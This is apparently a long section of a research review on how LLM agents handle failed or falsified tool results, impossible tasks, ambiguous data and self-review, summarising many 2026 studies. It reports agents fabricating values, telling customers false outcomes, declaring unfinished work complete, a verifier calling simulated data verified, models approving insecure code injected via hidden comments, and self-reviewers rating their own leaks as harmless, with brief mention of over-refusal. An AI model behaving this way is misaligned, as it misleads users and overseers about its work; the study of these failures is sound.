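### Explicit errors and plausible false values

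In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. The tasks used simulations of ordinary software, such as a travel-booking service, a trading platform and a file system. A layer of code between the agent and its tools could cause one fault per trial. Three kinds of fault gave the agent an explicit error: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a parameter as if its name had changed. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the layer altered the result while keeping its form, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

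Six models attempted 24 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials added an instruction to check results, for 1,920 in all. A judge model read the tool's result and the agent's next message and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there was a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
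|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A wrong value in the right form | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents that often complain about sound results will sometimes complain about a wrong one by coincidence. Suppose agents make unrelated complaints at the same rate $b$ in every condition and truly detect a share $d$ of the faults. The observed rate is then $d + (1-d)b$, so

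$$d = \frac{\text{observed rate} - b}{1 - b}.$$

A rough correction with $b = 26.8\%$ gives agents detection rates of about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for wrong values. The judge counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it.

Extended reasoning didn't help. In three pairs of related models, the version with extended reasoning detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the other version. That version changed its next action more often, but was no more likely to finish in the right state.

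Two other studies also found that the error signal matters a great deal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the type of fault mattered more than the model, and that a second model reduced invented answers by checking the agent's work against the tool outputs. Such a monitor can catch a number that no tool returned, but not a false number that a tool did return, because the agent's answer will match the output.

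Tool builders can prevent some of these faults by making a tool return an error when it breaks. *From FAIR to AWARE* catalogues 28 incidents from its authors' own systems. In one, a broken literature search reported that it had found no relevant documents, so the agent answered without any literature and nobody received a warning.

### Newer models and better instructions

Kraishan tested versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, some newer, with three tools. They put a false answer into web search results, a false claim into a subagent's summary of a document, and a false number into the output of a program that runs code. They also recorded which questions each model could answer correctly without the tool.

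| Tool | Agent used the false result | Agent used it on questions it got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents used wrong values much more often when the values were plausible. The search figure in the table covers values that used to be correct or are easily confused with the answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Agents used invented names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and unrelated values, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 12.6% of the time.

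On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each used the plausible false value about half the time. Neither Kraishan nor Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

Some agents noticed the conflict but still passed on the false value. When Qwen3-30B-Think gave a false number from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct number 73.0% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that used a false search or code result included a warning to the user. The factory agents that computed a failing diagnostic and carried on had the same problem.

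Telling models to check tool results helped a little at best. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. This lowered the rate at which the models used false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the rate for false code results from 40.2% to 30.4%. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rate for false search results further, to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

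Further calls to the same tool probably helped so little because the researchers had falsified those results too. A question with a known answer would have been more useful, just as factories test a gauge on parts of known size. The code tool multiplied or divided every number it printed by the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent that asked it for 2 + 2 might have got 4.8.

### Why rereading a result doesn't expose a false one

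Suppose an agent looks up a share price and the tool returns 140 dollars. Let $x$ be this value and $C$ everything else in the agent's context. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the value is wrong:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid x, C)}{\Pr(\text{right} \mid x, C)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid C)}{\Pr(\text{right} \mid C)} \times \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{wrong}, C)}{\Pr(x \mid \text{right}, C)}.$$

The last fraction compares how likely the tool is to return 140 when it is faulty and when it is working. If 140 is about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the agent can't tell from the value whether the tool worked. If 1% of the tool's results are wrong, this one still has about a 1% chance of being wrong, however often the agent rereads it.

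The odds change if $C$ contains something that conflicts with the value, such as a price of 100 dollars from a minute earlier. Kraishan gives other examples, including a fuel level above the tank's capacity and an item missing from a list that was longer a moment ago. So an agent needs other evidence about a plausible false value to catch it.

Without such evidence, a false search result can be worse than no result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, all now old, on questions that required combining facts from different pages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with no results and 9.5 with plausible but wrong ones. When an early result was wrong but later searches could return correct ones, it scored 39.1, recovering most of the lost points.

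### When the contradicting evidence arrives

Agents often can get this evidence but don't do so in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 trials in which a tool gave an agent false information and the agent could have found a contradiction before using it. In one type of task, a customer asks to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the researchers have blocked the update, so the stored reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

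He and colleagues analysed 141 runs of this task by five models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it treated the change as made |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents that saw the evidence in time were misled much less often. The comparison isn't controlled, because the agents decided whether to look, and the models differed greatly in how often they did. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled in one. DeepSeek-V4-pro never looked in any of its 30 runs and was misled every time. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, but it had already used the claim, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

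The researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, and the number of misled runs rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. In the second, they made the stored record agree with the false message, so agents had no contradiction to find, and the number rose from 47 of 56 to all 56.

Agents may miss an error even when other data in the same record contradicts it. In another task, the researchers changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. A line of code comparing the two dates would have caught the error, so the agents lacked only a reason to compare them.

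### Getting a second reading from a better source

A second reading helps only if it can contradict the first. He and colleagues set out five conditions for this. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to check its spreadsheet against a separate count of discharges:

| Condition | What it requires | A count that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the original | The manager's rough recollection |
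| Same subject | It concerns the same thing | The count for the hospital across town |
| Same scope | It concerns the same period or state | Last year's count |
| Independence | The fault did not alter it as well | A summary tab that counts the remaining rows |
| Sufficiency | It is enough to contradict the original | A count of patients, when some were discharged several times |

The monthly totals in the hospital's billing system might meet all five conditions. If billing shows 400 discharges in March and the spreadsheet has 352, the agent knows that rows are missing, but not why.

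Independence is the easiest condition to get wrong, because two sources can look separate but share an origin. If the billing office takes its totals from the clerk's spreadsheet, the totals will match the spreadsheet even if the clerk has deleted rows. The agent can't detect the shared origin by comparing the numbers, so it needs a record of where each number came from, or someone who knows.

Tool builders can automate the second reading. After every change to a reservation, for example, a program could fetch the stored record and put it in the agent's context next to the success message. The agent would then see the record before replying to the customer, although the 17 misled runs in the first row of the reservation table suggest that it might still ignore the record.

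### Information that disappears before it reaches the agent

A scientific agent often reaches a database through an interface (API) provided by the database's owner and a wrapper, written by another developer, that connects the API to the agent. Either one can leave something out. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or altered results without alerting the agent or the user.

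Researchers examined 15 databases and other resources in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A language model read the documentation and proposed likely faults, and the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand. They confirmed 91 failures, including 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so about 85% arose before the agent received anything. The researchers chose these tools because the documentation already suggested problems, so the results don't measure how often scientific tools fail overall.

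One failure involved ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. Only some of the records that laboratories submit count towards a variant's overall classification, and the API marks which ones do. The wrapper dropped that mark, so an agent could cite a record in support of the classification when that record didn't count towards it. Another failure involved AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website shows the predicted chance that a peptide also damages red blood cells, but its API leaves this out, so an agent using the API to choose peptides for a new drug would not see the prediction.

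An agent may present incomplete data as complete, which Singh and colleagues call "silent amplification". For example, an API might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might describe them as "the records". An agent may be able to catch this, since a count of exactly 1,000 is suspicious and it can request the next page. A missing field is harder to notice because nothing in the result shows that the field ever existed. The agent would have to compare the wrapper's output with the API's documentation or raw response.

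The agent itself caused a few of the failures. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, reports a score equal to $-10\log_{10}(Q)$, where $Q$ is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 50 therefore means $Q = 0.00001$. The agent described the score as a general measure of confidence, a mistake it could have corrected by looking up the formula in the tool's documentation.

### Recording origins and versions

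*From FAIR to AWARE* proposes that publishers attach a machine-readable contract to each dataset. The contract would identify the exact version and include a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. It would also list the units, known defects, instructions for loading the data and the comparisons the data can support.

The proposal includes a sample contract for sea surface temperatures from a climate simulation. It requires users to exclude or correct the years 1850 to 1870 because of a known drift at the start of the simulation. It also rules out year-by-year comparison with observations, since the simulation isn't meant to reproduce the weather of particular years. A climate scientist might already know both facts, but an agent couldn't work them out from the temperatures.

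An intact file can still lack some of the data an agent requested. In one incident, a system had saved weather observations for June to August in a file labelled by variable, years and region, but not by month. When an agent later asked for all twelve months, the system gave it this file. Three months of data then became the baseline for comparing several climate models, and nothing the agent read mentioned the missing months. A checksum would not have caught the error, because the file was intact. The proposed remedy is a delivery manifest, which lists what the agent requested, what it received and what the system left out. An entry such as "12 months requested, 3 delivered" would have revealed that months were missing.

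Someone has to record all this information. One archive had to rewrite 1,768 terse descriptions before agents could search it in ordinary language. Some of the information is also hard to find. The precipitation files from one climate model list the wrong unit, and the research team found the correct conversion only in a comment in its own code. The proposal describes how to test whether these contracts reduce errors, but does not report such a test.

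### Requiring proof that a task is complete

An agent's own statements are also data that later steps may rely on. If an agent records that a supplier has signed a contract, the next agent may pay the supplier without checking. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a program that records the rules, facts and evidence behind an agent's work. Each task has a definition of done, and MATRIX closes the task only if a receipt contains evidence that meets it. The agent's claim to have finished is not enough. Failed receipts stay in the log, so a later success can't hide them.

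In one test, a small model called Phi-4 planned the steps for approving a new supplier and reviewed its own plan. One of the six steps concerned a data-processing agreement, and Salas deliberately left out the evidence that step required. Without MATRIX, the agent declared the whole job complete in all three runs, whereas MATRIX kept the step open each time. In a second version of the test, MATRIX closed the step only after receiving a countersigned agreement. Because Salas created the gap on purpose, the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often agents need it.

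The same records show what to redo when a source changes. When Salas changed a privacy rule partway through the job, MATRIX looked up which steps depended on the old version and repeated one step in each of three runs. A system without these records had to repeat all six steps in each run to be safe, for a total of 18. Both finished with up-to-date work.

An agent can also reach the right decision from the wrong source. In another test, an agent applied company policies using a searchable set of documents that included drafts and expired exceptions. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that did not apply, such as a research note with no authority. Checking only the decision would have missed this, and the same error could lead to a wrong decision when the documents disagree. A separate step that judged which documents applied removed the bad citations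 when it ran only on the cases the agent had flagged. When it ran on every case, two runs still cited an irrelevant exception.

A valid receipt is of little use if the rule that defines validity is wrong. Salas also wrote a rule to decide whether a set of documents was complete enough to support a decision. The rule worked on the original examples, but it rejected all 30 new sets, of which 23 were incomplete and seven were complete. Salas concludes that software can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong for the job.

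### What a provenance record leaves open

A provenance record shows how a number was produced, but the number can still be wrong. One climate service in the catalogue of incidents stored its data on a grid with longitudes from 0 to 360 degrees, but looked up western locations with negative longitudes. The program chose the nearest grid cell, which for any negative number was close to 0 degrees, so a request for New York would have returned temperatures from eastern Spain. The fault lasted about fourteen months and never caused a crash.

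A complete provenance record for one of those temperatures would have named a real dataset, the correct version and the code that ran. Anyone who repeated the steps would have got the same Spanish temperature. Once somebody suspected that the temperature was wrong, an investigator could have used the record to find the faulty line and every result that depended on it. A program could have raised that suspicion on the first day by measuring the distance between the requested location and the grid cell that was returned.

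Reading the output was less effective. For more than two years, another part of the service swapped latitude and longitude when it looked up local wildlife, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the world. When a deep-sea fish appeared in an answer about an inland garden, the model explained it as a sign that the sea was nearby. People who casually reviewed such answers repeatedly accepted them.

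## Checking whether the data and tools can answer the question

Data can be accurate and fully traceable and still not contain the answer, as with the one-hospital spreadsheet. Before starting, an agent should check whether it can answer the question with its data and tools, and stop or ask if it can't. The simplest case to test is a task that needs a tool the agent doesn't have.

### Removing the tool that a task needs

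Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made impossible tasks out of solvable ones. Their method, FeasiGen, starts with four existing collections of tasks in which the agent may use only a fixed list of tools. Three models attempt each task. FeasiGen keeps the tasks that all three complete, and removes the tools that every successful run used. If $T$ is the full list of tools and $S_j$ is the set that model $j$ used, the agent is left with

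$$T' = T \setminus (S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3).$$

Suppose the task is to pay a bill. The three models may look up the account in different ways, but if all of them call the payment tool, FeasiGen removes that tool.

This produced 1,036 tasks. A tool that three models share could be the obvious choice but not the only one that works, so two people with experience building agents checked a sample of 283 tasks. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In most of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

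The researchers told each agent to judge first whether it could complete the task with the tools it had. If not, it had to reply with the word STOP and name what was missing. They also told it not to answer from memory or use unrelated tools as a workaround. The main measure is the false continue rate:

$$\Pr(\text{agent proceeds} \mid \text{task is impossible}).$$

Across nine models, the rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Impossible customer-service tasks, which need long chains of steps, were the hardest to recognise, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99.1% of them. Going ahead also used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

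The researchers read 100 cases in which an agent went ahead with an impossible task, and in 91 of them the agent simply wrote an answer. They suggest that the models had memorised the answers, because the tasks come from public datasets. They also report how many impossible tasks each model "completed" correctly, but these counts equal the number of tasks on which each model failed to stop, so they don't show how many of the answers were right.

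GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most reliably, but they completed only about 51% and 50% of the original, solvable tasks, compared with 56% to 60% for the other seven models. They may have refused some tasks they could have done, but Cheng and colleagues don't report those refusals separately.

### Splitting planning from execution

In a second experiment, one model (the planner) worked out what the task required and another (the executor) carried out the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false continue rate, averaged over the four task collections, was 54.6% when it worked alone and 17.5% when it carried out plans by GPT-5.5. These figures match the ones the paper gives for how much dividing the work reduced the average rate, though its wording suggests an average over all the models. Some of the reduction probably comes from bringing in GPT-5.5, which had a rate of only 23.5% by itself.

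It is fairer to compare each planner with the same model working alone:

| Model | False continue rate alone | Rate as planner, with another model executing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The rate still fell for all four models. A likely reason is that the planner has to list what the task needs before any agent calls a tool, which makes a missing tool easier to spot.

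However, the researchers ran these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that refused everything would get a perfect score. Qwen3.5-122B went from worst of the four models to best. Planning may have helped it a great deal, or the model may have become too ready to refuse, as GPT-6 Astra did on some factory tasks once it was allowed to stop.

How well an agent notices missing tools is also only partial evidence of how well it notices unsuitable data. An agent can read its list of tools and see that none makes payments, but data can be unsuitable even when nothing is missing. The hospital's spreadsheet opens normally, has a column for readmissions and gives a percentage, so the agent has to know what the column measures to notice the problem.

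### Assuming what a column means

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested whether agents could work this out from published research data, using eight studies of brain activity in mice. An agent had to convert each study's data into a common format so that a simple model (a decoder) could learn to predict the mouse's behaviour from its brain activity. The agent had the data, the paper, the original analysis code and instructions to check its understanding against several sources. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each attempted every dataset three times, for a total of 48 runs.

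Every run produced data in the required format. Two human evaluators then rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions against solutions that the researchers had written by hand. The first evaluator found 159 of them (13%) wrong or concerning. That may sound low, but each run involved about 26 decisions. If every decision had an independent 13% chance of being faulty, the share of runs with no faults would be

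$$0.87^{26} \approx 3\%.$$

Real faults are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but runs without any were indeed rare.

In one study, each trial had a correct side, left or right, and the agent had to record which side the mouse licked. The data file has a field called R, which is true or false for each trial. Four of the six runs copied R as "the mouse licked right". In fact, it means that right was the correct side:

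| Correct side | Outcome | Side the mouse licked | Side recorded by copying R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Hit | Right | Right |
| Right | Miss | Left | Right |
| Left | Hit | Left | Left |
| Left | Miss | Right | Left |

Copying R therefore gives the wrong side whenever the mouse makes a mistake. The agents could have discovered this, because the same file lists the hits and misses and the time of every lick. In one of the two successful runs, the agent worked out the side from the instruction and the outcome, and in the other it looked up the first lick after the signal to respond.

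The decoder's score did not reveal the error, because decoders trained on the four faulty versions were 4% to 7% more accurate than one trained on the researchers' own version. A decoder can learn to predict the correct side about as well as the side the mouse licked, so a good score doesn't show that the agent has interpreted the column correctly.

Data conventions caused similar trouble. In another dataset, +1 means that the mouse chose left and −1 means right. All three Claude Code runs assumed the opposite, and one stated the assumption in a code comment. All three Codex runs found the right convention in the source code of the dataset's software library. In a third dataset, all six runs wrote in their notes that several "experiments" could belong to one recording session, but still treated each experiment as a session.

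Newer models and better instructions helped. Opus 5 with a revised prompt made acceptable decisions 91% of the time on average, according to judge models, but some of its runs still contained errors.

A second agent with the same materials wasn't a good safeguard. Without the researchers' solutions, one agent judge found 28% of the mistakes that the first human evaluator had marked, and another found 56%. With the solutions, they found 72% and 86%, but about two thirds of the decisions they flagged were acceptable. The solutions helped because they contained an expert's reading of the data, which the judges couldn't reliably reconstruct without them. People also disagreed about some decisions, and the second human evaluator marked only 60% of the mistakes that the first had found.

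### Questions that do have an answer in the data

Agents are better at choosing data when the right data exist and are clearly described. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues gave three agents 104 questions about 17 datasets. One question asks which English-language books in a category have a perfect average rating. The researchers split each dataset across at least two databases and deliberately made the data messy. For example, the same book might be bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in another. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, was right 57% of the time.

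A judge model sorted a sample of the wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 57% | A search for MALE also matched FEMALE |
| A plan that could not give the right answer | 31% | The agent averaged each book's average rating instead of all the reviews |
| The wrong data | 11% | The agent looked for a book's language in the wrong column |

The exact shares are uncertain. One of the researchers reviewed 30 cases and agreed fully with the judge on 20, and a second judge model put faulty code at 44% and bad plans at 42%. But both judges found wrong data to be a much less common cause than faulty code or bad plans.

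This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that agents notice unanswerable questions, because every question in the benchmark has one correct answer that the data can supply. Reviewers reworded questions they found ambiguous, and the researchers left out open-ended ones such as "why are my sales going down?"

Outside a benchmark, some planning errors could also be misunderstandings of the request. Suppose one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 reviews that average three stars. The average of the two books' ratings is 4, while the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02. Either could answer "What is the average rating?", depending on whether the person asking wants the average across books or across reviews.

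The benchmark also shows that agents can choose the right data and still miss a fault in it. In a dataset on US government spending, the researchers had altered contract numbers, for instance by replacing a zero with the letter O, so records for the same contract no longer matched. Agents given a hint about this investigated it, but agents without the hint never discovered the problem and gave wrong answers. They could have looked for it by counting the records with no match in the other database.

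Hints can also do harm. One agent had the right answer, but after reading a warning about altered records that did not affect the question, it assumed it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues found that removing the hints changed each agent's overall accuracy by at most four percentage points.

### Running a task and reviewing what it tests

People who build tests for agents face the same problem, because the materials and the scoring have to fit the question. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, had an agent build test tasks automatically. Each task had an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a program that scored the result. Software first ran the task twice. If $g$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the task had to satisfy

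$$g(\text{reference solution}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad g(\text{doing nothing}) = 0.$$

A second agent then compared the instruction with the scoring program. It could read the files but not change them, and it had to base its verdict on specific evidence in them.

Over 1,451 rounds of building, running the task rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed, which is more than half of those that remained. These were its most common findings, and a single round could have several:

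| Finding | Rounds |
|---|---|
| An agent could pass by a shortcut, without doing the intended work | 565 |
| The scoring program did not test the requested outcome | 323 |
| The scoring program required something that the instruction did not mention | 255 |
| The instruction left out a rule that the agent needed | 220 |

Running a task once with its reference solution and once with no work done can't reveal a shortcut that neither run takes. Suppose the task is to write a report on last year's sales, and the scoring program checks only that a report file exists. The reference solution passes and doing nothing fails, as they should, but an empty file would also pass. A scoring program that gives a pass when the work hasn't been done resembles an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis.

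The builder once turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task. A reference solution and scoring program for the new task could still agree perfectly and pass both runs, so someone has to compare the new task with the original question to catch the error.

The reviewer ran on the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6-sol, in a separate session, so finding many of these faults didn't require a second model. It probably helped that the reviewer had a different job and specific faults to look for. But when the researchers checked 20 accepted tasks by hand, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. They don't report a similar check of the rejected tasks, some of which may have been sound.

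### Reviewing the question separately from the evidence

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that builds questions for professional analysts from public documents, such as company filings and court records. The system splits this kind of review between two reviewers. One sees only what the agent answering the question will see, and judges whether the question makes sense, has a single answer, and can be answered with the allowed tools and the information available by a stated date. The other also sees the evidence, the reference answer and the scoring rules, and checks that they all agree.

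At first review, the reviewer who saw only the question sent back 22% of the finance tasks and 7% of the law tasks. The reviewer who saw everything sent back 47% and 38%, respectively. It makes sense to keep the two roles separate because a reviewer who already knows the intended answer may not notice that the question allows other answers.

Before either review, a separate agent works out the answer from the selected evidence without seeing the reference answer, and a third agent compares the two answers. This exposed faults in 5.9% of the candidate finance tasks and 16.2% of the candidate law tasks. Code also checks every quotation and calculation. Finance specialists later reviewed 186 finished tasks and judged that 93.5% needed no substantive changes.

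Two agents can agree on an answer because they received the same incomplete evidence. In one case, an agent reproduced the reference answer, but the full documents supported a better one. To find it, a reviewer has to go back to the sources and look for what the first agent left out.

One of the finance tasks shows how much a given set of data can support. The bank SouthState increased its reserve for bad loans by 33% in six months. The task asks whether this means that its loans had become riskier. Total lending grew by 39% over the same period, so the reserve per dollar of loans changed by a factor of

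$$\frac{1.33}{1.39} \approx 0.96.$$

The bank's reserve grew but fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of total lending, so the increase doesn't show that the loans became riskier. All six models tested got this right, but three also attributed the increase to the bank's acquisitions, a cause the evidence did not establish.

Chen and colleagues also found that it helps to write the question after checking the answer. A question written first tends to require details that the evidence can't support. In 20 attempts that started with the question, 15 reached an answer that seemed to pass, five of them only after corrections to the details. When the system wrote the question last for the same 20 tasks, only one needed such a correction.

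An agent working for a real person can't choose a question to fit the data and tools, because the person has already asked one. The agent can suggest a narrower question, but the person has to decide whether its answer would be useful.

### What the files can settle and what the requester has to decide

VADE also requires an agent to compare the evidence with the question point by point. For each piece of evidence, the agent checks whether it concerns the right organisation, period, units and population. The hospital's agent could do something similar before it starts:

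| Point to compare | What the manager's question needs | What the spreadsheet contains | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Discharges before and after the programme began | A discharge date for each row | The agent, by reading the dates |
| Event | Returns to hospital | Returns to this hospital | The manager, who has to say whether returns elsewhere count |
| Population | The patients the manager has in mind | Heart-failure patients | The manager, who has to say which patients matter |
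| Meaning of "readmitted" | A known rule for planned returns, such as a second operation | A column of yes and no | The agent, if the folder has a guide to the columns, or otherwise whoever keeps the records |

The agent can fill in the third column from the file and notice every mismatch in the table, but it can't always decide whether a mismatch matters. If the manager only wants to know how many beds to keep free, returns to this hospital may be the right thing to count.

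The same file can therefore suit one purpose and not another, as one of the mouse datasets shows. The agent had to decide which of about four million recorded neurons to keep. The original researchers had selected particular neurons for some of their analyses, but Zhang and Branson wanted a dataset for general use. The three Claude Code runs did not make such a selection. The three Codex runs each used a different selection rule and kept between 2.5% and 8.7% as many neurons as the reference solution. One of them excluded every neuron from the primary visual cortex.

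A narrow selection might have been right for someone studying how neurons respond to a reward. When the agent doesn't know the purpose and can't ask, it is safer to keep all the neurons and label each one with its brain region. The next user can filter out neurons they don't need but can't recover ones missing from the file.

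## Reviewing work outside the context that produced it

When an agent that has misread a column reviews its own work, the misreading is still in its context. The simplest remedy is to have the same model review the work in a fresh context. This helps to the extent that the agent misses the error because it did the work.

### The same patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches, which are small changes to code, for real issues in open-source projects. The models then rated how correct each patch was on a ten-point scale. The researchers kept the patch fixed and changed where it appeared:

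| Condition | What the model sees | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A new conversation in which a user presents the patch | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | The patch as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to rate it | 0.92 |
| Same turn | One request to write a patch and rate it in the same reply | 0.89 |

The projects' tests showed which patches worked. AUROC measures how well the ratings separate passing patches from failing ones. If $r_+$ is the rating of a randomly chosen passing patch and $r_-$ that of a randomly chosen failing one, then

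$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r_+ = r_-).$$

The model rated a failing patch above a passing one about 1% of the time in the baseline, 8% when it had written the patch in its previous turn, and 11% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. These rates count ties as half, so random guessing would give 50%.

The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so a reviewer of this kind inflates its ratings most for the patches it should reject. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order of the patches and the AUROC would not have changed.

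Khullar and colleagues found the same bias in judgments about safety. They hid comments in code telling the model to write something insecure, kept the patches in which it did so, and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it had written the patch itself in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

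Telling the model it was the author had little effect. When a user presented the patch in a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the request named that model, another model or nobody as the author. Removing the author's name from a review request is therefore no substitute for moving the work to a new context. The researchers compare the bias to people's tendency to defend a choice they have committed to, but they did not identify its cause inside the models.

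Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. The researchers tested this only with Claude Sonnet 4 rating harmful code, so other models might respond differently.

All the models are now old, having come out between 2024 and August 2025. They include Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and four other OpenAI models. The conversations were also short. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how large the bias is in a current agent that has worked for hundreds of steps.

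### Why a self-reviewer does better in tests than in use

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed collection of patches that people or other models wrote. These tests can miss bias that appears when a model reviews its own patches. Khullar and colleagues found that when they put another model's patches in the reviewing model's own turn, the AUROC was 0.99, as good as in a new context. The bias mostly appeared when the model had written the patches itself.

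Suppose a developer accepts any patch the agent rates 7 or higher, because only 5 of 100 failing patches in the test collection scored that high. When the agent reviews its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them, it gives failing patches higher ratings, and more than 5 in 100 are accepted. To find this out in advance, the developer has to test the agent on patches it has just written, in the same kind of conversation it will use later.

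It is unclear which model produced these scores. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap may come from using two different reviewers. Across many pairs of models, ratings rose most when the same model wrote and rated the patch, which supports the general point. There are exceptions, since some bias also appeared in scenarios about phishing emails and other computer use, where the researchers had supplied the actions.

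### A direct comparison of fresh and same-session review

A fresh context brought much less benefit when the task was to find specific errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under several conditions:

| Review | Reported problems that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
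|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Once, in the session that wrote the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| A second time in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the other two columns, so a reviewer can't score high by reporting everything or almost nothing. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session was not statistically significant.

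An earlier version of the paper reported a clear lead over both, based on the first of three runs. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. With that run included, the lead would be significant again. Song can't check the remaining same-model records against raw output either, so the results are weak evidence for or against a lead.

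The design may also hide some of the bias. Separate sessions planted the errors, so the model was looking for faults it had not introduced while writing. This resembles a test on other authors' patches, where Khullar and colleagues found the bias mostly disappeared.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

If an agent has stopped questioning its work, a new reader might use evidence that the agent passed over. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task and pass messages to each other.

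In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

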